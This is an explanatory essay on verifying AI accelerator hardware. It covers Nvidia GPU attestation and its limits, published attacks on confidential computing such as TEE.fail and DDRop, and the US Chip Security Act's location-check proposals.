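An audit like Britain's can connect source code to a firmware file, but the owner of an accelerator still has to check whether that particular device is running the file. Attestation is a way to do this remotely. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, as part of their confidential computing mode. Nvidia lists the H20 among the GPUs that support this mode, so Chinese owners could run the check on the model that their regulator accused of having a backdoor.

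### From a fused key to a signed report

Nvidia keeps much of the system's design secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's driver and experiments on an H100. An attestation goes through six steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret device key into the GPU's fuses. Each GPU has a different key, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the device as a genuine Nvidia GPU.
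2. At start-up, the GPU computes hashes of its firmware and settings, called measurements. It combines some of them with its fused secret to produce a second key, the attestation key.
3. The customer's checking software, called the verifier, sends the GPU a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The GPU answers with a report of 64 records, most of them hashes of a piece of firmware or a setting, and signs it with the attestation key.
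5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means failure.

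The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing a report that the GPU signed before someone changed its firmware. A developer's outline of the process on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists sending this number as the first step. *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that the order of the steps can vary.

Customers can run the verifier themselves or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the comparison in the cloud. The service returns a signed token that other software can accept as proof that the GPU passed. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring product uses the service for daily checks, and Nvidia recommends it in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The service collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, according to Nvidia's privacy notice.

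A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. The customer's programs run on the server's main processor, inside a confidential virtual machine encrypted by Intel's or AMD's hardware. The processor signs its own report. On Blackwell servers with Intel processors, the customer checks both this report and the GPU's, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The customer therefore relies on both Nvidia and the processor's maker, and a flaw in the processor can undo the protection on the GPU.

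### Four accelerators and one alarm

Suppose a company runs the same check on four accelerators of the same model. A is as Nvidia intended. An outsider has altered the firmware on B. C runs a harmful release that Nvidia signed under a government order. D runs approved firmware, but a foundry employee added a hardware Trojan to its circuits. The table shows one measurement from each, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

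| Accelerator | What is wrong | Measured hash | Nvidia's reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 4f9a | 4f9a | Pass |
| B | Outsider altered the firmware | b216 | 4f9a | Fail |
| C | Nvidia signed harmful firmware | 83d0 | 83d0 | Pass |
| D | Circuits contain a Trojan | 4f9a | 4f9a | Pass |

Secure boot should already stop B from running the altered firmware. Attestation helps if secure boot has a flaw, or if the outsider signed the firmware with a stolen key. A stolen key produces a valid signature, but Nvidia never published a reference measurement for that file, so the comparison still fails unless the thief also gets a false reference measurement signed. Attestation depends on the code that takes the measurements, because an outsider who controlled that code could make B report 4f9a.

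C passes because Nvidia's build process creates the reference measurements together with the driver and firmware, as Nvidia explains. A harmful release would come with a matching reference, so nobody would have to falsify a hash. The company could notice that C runs a different version from A, but every ordinary update also changes the version.

D passes because none of the measurements covers its transistors. Nvidia's list of measured items includes the hardware configuration, but this means the settings the chip starts with. The factory adds the Trojan before Nvidia loads the device key, so D has a genuine key and a valid certificate. Apart from the device's identity and the random number, its report could be the same as A's.

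Researchers who build on GPU attestation usually assume that the hardware can be trusted. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest facts about large AI models, explicitly treats the H100's hardware as trusted. This is reasonable for a project about dishonest cloud operators, but it means the results can't show that the chip itself is trustworthy.

### When the vendor is the suspect

Nvidia advertises attestation as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified. It gives cloud customers the confirmation they need without relying on the data centre's operator, but they must still trust Nvidia, which installs the device key, signs its certificate, writes most of the firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the server that reports revoked certificates. The check is therefore circular if Nvidia itself is suspected of tampering, because it compares one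 thing Nvidia vouches for with another.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that an outsider has altered a GPU's firmware, and that an altered GPU would pass attestation 1% of the time and a clean one 99% of the time. If the GPU passes, the chance of tampering falls to about 0.1%. If the owner instead thinks there is a 10% chance that Nvidia built in a backdoor, a pass leaves that chance at 10%, because a GPU with the backdoor would also pass 99% of the time.

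An H20 passing the check would therefore not be evidence for or against the accusation by China's internet regulator. The check could still help with another Chinese worry, that someone tampered with the chips during shipping. It would probably reveal altered GPU firmware but could miss an extra component on the circuit board.

Passing attestation also doesn't show that the protected mode is free of flaws. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million positions in the region that the server's software uses to reach the H100's control registers, the small storage locations that configure the chip. With the protected mode off, 7.94% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. Nvidia has not documented what most of the registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why those positions remain readable.

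Gu and colleagues also found that the mode encrypts the content of commands to the GPU's control processor but not all the information about them. A hostile operator might be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands without reading them. The researchers reported this to Nvidia as a weakness and did not suggest that anyone had planted it.

### The TEE.fail findings

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas that confidential computing creates. The researchers put a small device between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing through.

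The equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000, according to *TEE.fail*, a poster by the research team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). An attacker must also control the server's operating system. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, that one version of the device fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and that the attacker does not have to reconnect it.

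The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. With the same key, the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions and sometimes work out what they mean. Intel's earlier system for personal computers used stronger encryption that avoided this, but it protected only a few hundred megabytes. Server processors may have to protect a terabyte or more, and the stronger encryption would slow them down considerably.

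The consequences differed between the three chip companies.

On Intel processors, the team extracted the keys that sign attestation reports, including from machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report on any computer, even one with another company's processor.

On recent **AMD** Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. This means the attack can expose customers' secrets that the virtual machine is supposed to protect, but the team did not report stealing AMD's attestation key.

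The team defeated attestation on Nvidia GPUs without extracting a key from them. The GPU's report did not identify the virtual machine using it, so the team could present a valid report from a GPU in another computer as their own. Goodin quotes the researchers as writing that "we don't even own a GPU to begin with". Combined with a forged Intel report, the borrowed report made the verifier accept an unprotected workload as fully protected. The team demonstrated this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model.

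The borrowed report accurately described a GPU, but not the one the customer was using. In the example of the four accelerators, the customer would receive A's perfect report while the work ran on a fifth machine that nobody had checked.

The processor was probably an easier target for the researchers than the GPU would have been. A server's main memory sits on removable modules, while an H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the connections between them is difficult and could easily destroy the GPU. Nvidia's attestation was still vulnerable because it depends on a processor with exposed memory.

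### Whether physical attacks count

AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its protection does not cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) for the affected Xeon processors, from the fourth generation to the Xeon 6. Intel told the researchers that it could not repair the memory encryption with a microcode update. A spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the cost of owning a server. Nvidia replied that physical security, together with protections like Intel's, reduces the risk to its GPUs.

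Critics think the companies have excluded physical attacks, the danger that customers are paying to avoid. Schneier (2025) wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these systems are supposed to address. Moore, whose company scanned the internet for exposed management controllers, told Goodin the same. A customer who doesn't trust a data centre's operator has little reason to assume that the operator will never open a server.

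AMD described this exclusion in a technical paper in 2020 and Intel in a paper in 2021, both before the attack. But many users were still unaware of it. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about the technology were confusing, misleading or false. Even specialists differ on which attacks to exclude. Gu and colleagues' threat model includes an attacker with physical access to the server and excludes only more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package.

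How much TEE.fail matters depends on who has physical control of the machine. The largest cloud companies guard their buildings well, so an attacker would need an insider or a government order forcing the company to cooperate. A small hosting firm that wants to spy on its customers already has the server and unlimited time. An owner who runs accelerators in its own building has less to fear, because only the owner relies on the report. The attack most harms outsiders who can judge a remote machine only by its report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that after these attacks a valid report no longer implies that nobody has tampered with the server.

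### Repairs, and attacks that followed

Developers can fix the borrowing of GPU reports fairly easily. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the report that the processor signs, so the customer receives one signed statement about both chips. A processor working as designed will not sign a statement about a GPU in another building. But someone who has stolen Intel's attestation key can also sign the combined statement, so this fix helps only while the processor's key is safe.

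Chuang and colleagues report that several other services have begun to verify that a server is in a recognised cloud, or to accept only listed processors in secure locations. Secret Network, a blockchain service that the researchers had broken into on a test network, suspended the addition of new machines and kept a list of trusted ones. Intel (2025) suggests that data centre owners could show which certificates belong to their processors, so that customers can judge the building's security. These measures probably work, but they depend on guards and locked doors, which customers had hoped attestation would make unnecessary.

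A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can let a customer verify a genuine server and then divert the encrypted connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI, among others.

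In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) reported a cheaper attack on server memory. It uses a device, built from $159 in parts, that blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server once, and control of its software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it is the first attack of this kind to interfere with current server memory rather than only observe it.

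Without a stolen key, DDRop got a genuine Intel processor to sign a false statement about what a virtual machine had loaded at start-up, so a machine with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. Intel's optional, stronger mode of memory protection stops attackers from tampering with other customers' virtual machines in this way, but not from forging the report of a virtual machine they started themselves.

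Two further attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) lets an attacker read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers secret data from protected virtual machines. Both assume that the attacker controls the server's software, as a dishonest cloud company would. AMD therefore cannot dismiss them as it dismissed TEE.fail. Together with the flaws in AMD's microcode check and in the Milan processors' reports, they amount to many failures in a few years.

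None of these attacks extracted an Nvidia device key. They still affect Nvidia's customers, because a GPU in protected mode sends its data to the virtual machine on the processor, and an attacker who controls that virtual machine can read the data.

### A protective layer on the chip

On 12 November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a series of tamper-resistant chips. Attackers with laboratory equipment can sometimes reach a chip's circuits through the back of the silicon, so AMD covers the whole back with a second piece of silicon containing sensors. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the chip will not start if someone damages or removes this layer. The intended customers include defence companies, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of data-centre network equipment. *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową*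 (PurePC, 2026) reports that samples will be available in 2027 and production will start in 2028.

Versal chips are programmable chips with built-in processors, and AMD has not announced the same protection for its GPUs or server processors. The extra layer could make it much harder to open a chip and steal its device key, but it would not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, which intercept data between the processor and its memory modules, outside the area the layer covers. It also offers no protection against AMD or its foundries, because they make both pieces of silicon.

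### Checking without relying only on Nvidia

Intel's Trust Authority service can verify Nvidia's GPUs with its own copy of the verifier instead of Nvidia's cloud service, but it still gets the reference measurements and certificate status from Nvidia. Trustee, an open-source verifier, also relies on Nvidia when set up according to Nvidia's guide, which configures it to send the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service. A separate verifier protects a customer from errors or false answers by Nvidia's service, but it would pass C just as Nvidia's would.

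Owners can also use attestation to detect updates they haven't approved, whoever signed them, by keeping their own list of accepted measurements. If the company in the example had recorded 4f9a when it tested its accelerators and accepted nothing else, C's 83d0 would have raised an alarm. This check doesn't show whether a new release is harmful, and it doesn't help if the harmful code was already present during the test.

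An audit centre like the one in Banbury could supply the missing judgement by reading the source code, confirming that the binary matches it, and publishing its own signed reference measurements. Customers would then compare a GPU's report with the auditors' list, and C would fail if the auditors had found the harmful code or had never received that code. The GPU would still sign the report with Nvidia's device key, so customers would have to trust the hardware to measure itself correctly. No public arrangement of this kind exists for Nvidia's GPUs.

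*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to avoid relying on the vendor's keys by identifying each GPU from tiny differences in how long its memory takes to respond. A customer could use this to check that they have the same chip this month as last month, which would make it harder to substitute another machine. The method can't show whether the chip was trustworthy to begin with, because a Trojan from the factory would also be present during the first measurement.

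### Certificates that list a machine's parts

A signed parts list can reveal tampering between the factory and the customer. The server maker records each machine's components and their serial numbers, and signs the list as a certificate. On delivery, the customer's software takes a new inventory and compares it with the signed list. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry association, has standardised such certificates, and Dell sells a version called Secured Component Verification.

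If a courier replaces a network card, the serial number will probably no longer match. The method is weaker against an added part, because the software lists only components that report their identity, and a spy chip like the one in Bloomberg's story would not. A careful counterfeiter might also copy the original serial number. The server maker signs the certificate, so the certificate provides no protection if the maker fitted the wrong part. An owner worried about this can open a few machines and check their parts against the list.

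### What an open design can prove

Two projects publish designs for a root of trust, the part that takes and signs the measurements. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a set of circuits with its own firmware that companies can build into processors and accelerators. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC began OpenTitan in 2019. Its first product is a separate security chip made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton.

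With an open design, outsiders can look for mistakes before criminals find them in finished products. They can simulate the circuits, write mathematical proofs about them and use AI tools that need the chip's source code. Had AMD published the code that checks its microcode, someone might well have noticed years earlier that it used an example key from a government publication. A manufacturer would also find it riskier to hide a backdoor in files that its competitors read. Caliptra also benefits owners because it can require their signature as well as the vendor's on its own firmware.

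How much confidence this gives depends on who has examined the code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, until 2014, although anyone could have read the source.

Openness also covers only the parts that the project publishes. If Nvidia put Caliptra into a GPU, the open circuits would correctly measure the GPU's closed firmware. C would still pass against Nvidia's reference, since Caliptra cannot determine what the firmware does. Nvidia would still issue the certificate that identifies the device. OpenTitan is not fully open either, because the foundry's standard cells and some analogue circuits remain confidential.

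The larger gap is that the public design files don't prove what was manufactured. A foundry that received a sound OpenTitan or Caliptra design could add an A2-style Trojan or change a few dopants without changing the public files. A chip company could also publish one version and manufacture another. The owner would again need chip imaging to rule out either.

A separate security chip would be more practical to inspect this way than a whole GPU. At the German and Belgian team's pace on its 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about 15 days for a chip of 10 square millimetres, compared with years for an H100. But the owner would need the chip's layout, which foundries usually keep confidential, and the much larger GPU would remain unexamined.

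## The Chip Security Act and location checks on exported AI chips

The key an accelerator uses to sign reports about its firmware could also help prove where the accelerator is. Members of the US Congress from both parties want such proof because smugglers keep getting American AI chips into China despite export restrictions that began in 2022.

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The true figure is uncertain because some smuggling goes undetected. Nvidia calls the diversion "insignificant". A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers'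 *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has illegally reached a "destination of concern", which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names.

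The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The amendment gives three examples and lets the Secretary accept others:

- On-site audits or inventories, carried out periodically at the place where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic attestations by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the Secretary trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for. These are statements by a company, not reports signed by a device.
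- Ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server measures how quickly the chip answers it.

The Secretary can require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. For example, an American cloud company might only have to certify that its chips in Germany are still there, while a reseller in Southeast Asia might have to accept pings.

The Secretary would have 210 days after the Act becomes law to report to Congress on which mechanisms to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and one year to put final rules into force. The rules could require companies to tell BIS if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The Act exempts chips inside the United States, network switches and ordinary processors.

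Under a separate clause, officials and courts may not read the Act as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

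### From one required technology to a choice of several

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) was shorter and a good deal stricter.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification built into every covered product | A reliable check for illegal diversion, by one of several methods |
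| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Later study of stronger controls | Includes checking what chips are used for and changing the functions of smuggled chips | Names neither of these |
| Stronger controls the Secretary finds appropriate | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Not directed by the Act |

The study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips could easily have led to a kill switch. China's regulator therefore had some reason to mention the tracking bills when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 that July.

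The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes it as requiring a reliable check "to the maximum extent practicable". By June this wording had become "to the extent consistent with" the Secretary's own recommendations, which gives the Secretary much more freedom to choose a weak mechanism. The June amendment also lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and certain other conditions are met. Congress would get 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification for it.

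In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran.

A senior House Republican released the text of the 2027 defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A Swedish news report, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), names the Chip Security Act as one of the three chip laws in the bill. On 9 December the bill was due before the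 House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers, so the Act was not yet law. Negotiators may also have changed the June wording.

### How a ping limits where a chip can be

In ping-based verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes on its own clock. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

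maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. Cable routes are also indirect, so the chip is probably even closer.

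Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Reply time | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fibre | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | Only over a link faster than ordinary fibre |
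| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A smuggler can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Forwarding the request to a chip in Hainan doesn't help either, because the extra distance adds at least 13 milliseconds. The method's main advantage over GPS is that it is harder to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export rules.

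A chip that is where it should be can also reply slowly, because of a busy network or a roundabout route, so a 30-millisecond reply from Johor would not prove that anyone had moved the chip. The server can send many requests and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. It can also compare replies to several landmarks, because the chip has to be within the distance limit for each one.

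The time the chip takes to sign also increases the maximum distance, so a 20-millisecond signature adds 3,000 km. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but a smuggler who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

Some borders are too close to a landmark for reply times to show which side a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not quite rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Inspectors would have to visit, or the system's operator would need more landmarks near the border.

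### What the method assumes about the key

The response time shows that something holding the chip's key is near the server, but this locates the chip only if nobody has copied the key. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every ping on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

Smugglers have physical possession of the chips and unlimited time to try to extract a stored key, although the recent attacks on confidential computing did not extract one from an Nvidia GPU. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their prototype identified previously fingerprinted GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

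Supporters reply that fooling the system is much harder for a data centre than for one chip. The Foundation for American Innovation says pings that run inside the chips' existing confidential computing mode would be a powerful and cheap deterrent, because a large smuggling project would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. Opening every chip to get its key would be extremely expensive at that scale, but a software flaw that revealed the key of any chip would be much cheaper to exploit.

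The Foundation concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. The June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes, so it favours software and firmware checks, at least at first. This is understandable, since a new circuit would take years to reach customers.

Smugglers can also disconnect the chips. A disconnected chip can't respond to pings, so the check can't show where it is. BIS would still learn, perhaps within a day, that the chip had gone missing, which it may never learn without a check. It could then start by questioning the last known buyer.

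CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most careful assessment of the options. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. They also simulated cost and detection in more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

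CSET expects pings to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but it does not present them as a complete solution. It warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention and recommends following up the leads with inspections.

Smugglers could also evade inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a smuggler with enough warning could move chips before the inspectors arrive. A March 2026 letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office mentions servers that smugglers used to fool auditors. Company attestations depend even more on trust, because they are only as reliable as the company's control over the machines.

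### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells a product that can do part of this. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Customers choose whether to install it. An open-source program, called an agent, runs on each server and sends readings to a website that Nvidia hosts. The readings include power use, temperature, workload, errors, the state of the memory and the links between chips, and the software configuration. Customers can see all their GPUs on one screen, grouped by site.

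Nvidia says the agent only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings or operation. It also says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. When the company announced the product, an Nvidia official said it could estimate a chip's location from how long communication with Nvidia's servers took.

The design addresses several objections to tracking, because customers can read the agent's source code, record what it sends and remove it. They still have to trust the closed-source driver and firmware that supply the readings, and Nvidia holds the data the agent sends. The promise that the agent is read-only applies to the releases so far, but customers can inspect a new release before they install it.

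The software is optional, which makes it acceptable to customers but nearly useless against a determined smuggler, who would not install it. It could still catch diversion by careless buyers or show that an honest buyer's chips had not moved. For it to do more, Nvidia or the government would have to make installation a condition of sale and treat a failure to report as a sign of possible diversion.

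In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent chip smuggling, and Nvidia did not answer directly. It described the amount of diversion as a drop in the bucket compared with China's own computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Less than two months later, Jensen Huang connected the product with smuggling in a statement to the Senate.

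### Feasible in private, "potentially infeasible" in public

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

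Foster is only one politician, and he wants the bill to pass, but his account fits the other evidence. Nvidia had already confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, so the company can locate the chips of a customer who cooperates.

The association's statement could still be partly right. The association speaks for the whole industry, including companies that may have nothing like Fleet Intelligence. A check that works when the owner cooperates is much easier to build than one that keeps working after a smuggler has bought the chip, blocked its connection and started looking for its key. No public test has shown that any company's location check would withstand this. The word "untested" therefore seems fair, but "infeasible" is hard to reconcile with a product Nvidia already offers.

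### What the Clipper chip does and doesn't prove

Opponents of the bill argue that a mandatory check would weaken the chips it is meant to protect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that required location checks would create new vulnerabilities, which could also harm allied countries that rely on American technology. David Reber of Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning in his 2025 post against kill switches.

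In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call if this block was invalid.

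In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that the checksum protecting the block was only 16 bits long. That allowed just 65,536 possible values, so a user's computer could try false blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour. The call was then encrypted as usual, but investigators could not recover its key. Few customers wanted the chip anyway, and the government soon gave up on it.

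The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users escape the government's access. It did not let anyone listen to a stranger's calls, though it is often cited as proof that a government access mechanism will let criminals in. The closest equivalent in a location check would be a flaw that let smugglers fake their position, which would make the check useless but would not harm an honest owner. Still, Clipper shows that experienced designers can make a serious mistake in such a mechanism, and the next mistake might be worse.

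The risk a ping adds depends on where engineers put it. A small program that passes a random number to the chip's existing signing function adds little risk to a server that already runs so much firmware. But the program needs an outside connection, and some operators deliberately keep their accelerators on isolated networks. The June amendment would let the Secretary accept audits for those sites. The 2025 bill had no alternative to location verification, so the security objection to it was stronger.

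The government's record of where every exported AI accelerator is and who uses it could be a more serious weakness than the ping, because it would be extremely useful to a spy or to a military planner choosing targets. The amendment requires the Secretary to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity, but only when developing later, stronger mechanisms. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would then not run them, but a break-in at the third party would be just as damaging.

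The comparison with Clipper is most convincing on foreign distrust. The government announced Clipper openly, and foreign buyers had good reason to avoid it because American agencies held the keys. A location check is much less intrusive, since it reveals where a chip is and not what it computes. But the chips it covers would be in other countries, many of them allies, and the records would go to Washington. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asks whether such built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Buyers may accept the controls while Nvidia has no equal, but reconsider when a competitor offers a similar chip without them.

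Other critics doubt that a chip's location reveals much about its use. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same location in both cases. The defence bill would address this separately by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

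### Whether the text rules out a kill switch

Supporters say that a disclosed and limited check is not a backdoor. They are right by the usual definition, because Congress would require the check in a public law and the Commerce Department would write the rules after public consultation. The check would be a documented remote function that the owner cannot refuse, and it would be more open than the trackers hidden in some server shipments.

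The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text does not forbid them. It says that nothing in the Act may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require a kill switch. To prohibit such a requirement, Congress could have written that the Secretary "may not require" one.

The difference matters most for the later, stronger mechanisms. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary must assess possible improvements. The assessment must cover methods of preventing tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". A lock that disables a smuggled chip would fit that description. The Secretary *may* then require the improvements. Read literally, the clause on kill switches does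 not restrict this power, because the Secretary would be choosing to require the improvements, not following a direction to do so.

A court might well decide that Congress meant to rule out kill switches altogether, since the clause would otherwise have very little effect. But a court might never rule on the question, because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

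The same list of limits preserves the Secretary's other powers under export law. The government can already attach conditions to export licences, so it could try to demand a kill switch without the Chip Security Act. But the Act could make such a demand easier to carry out, because the software, the servers and the register of chips would already exist.

Foster has wanted to go further from the start. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation the next year, requiring advanced GPUs to have a valid operating licence before they could connect. The licence issuer could disable a customer's accelerators by refusing to renew their licences, and a fault in the licensing system could disable them by accident. This would be a kill switch, though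 a publicly known one. It would need a new vote in Congress, which is probably a stronger obstacle than anything in the June text.

Technical limits could protect chip owners better than the wording of the law. The amendment allows the location check to run either in a separate, read-only program with public source code or inside signed firmware. As long as the check stays in the separate program, an owner can see when a new version starts to do more. A check inside signed firmware is harder to remove, so it works better against smugglers, but the owner has no comparable way to see what the next release will do.

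## Chips that rival states would both have to trust

Under the Chip Security Act, one government would check chips designed by companies it can give orders to. An agreement between rival governments would need checks that both trust. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train an AI model. Each would want to confirm that the other was keeping to the limit without revealing its own models, data and code.

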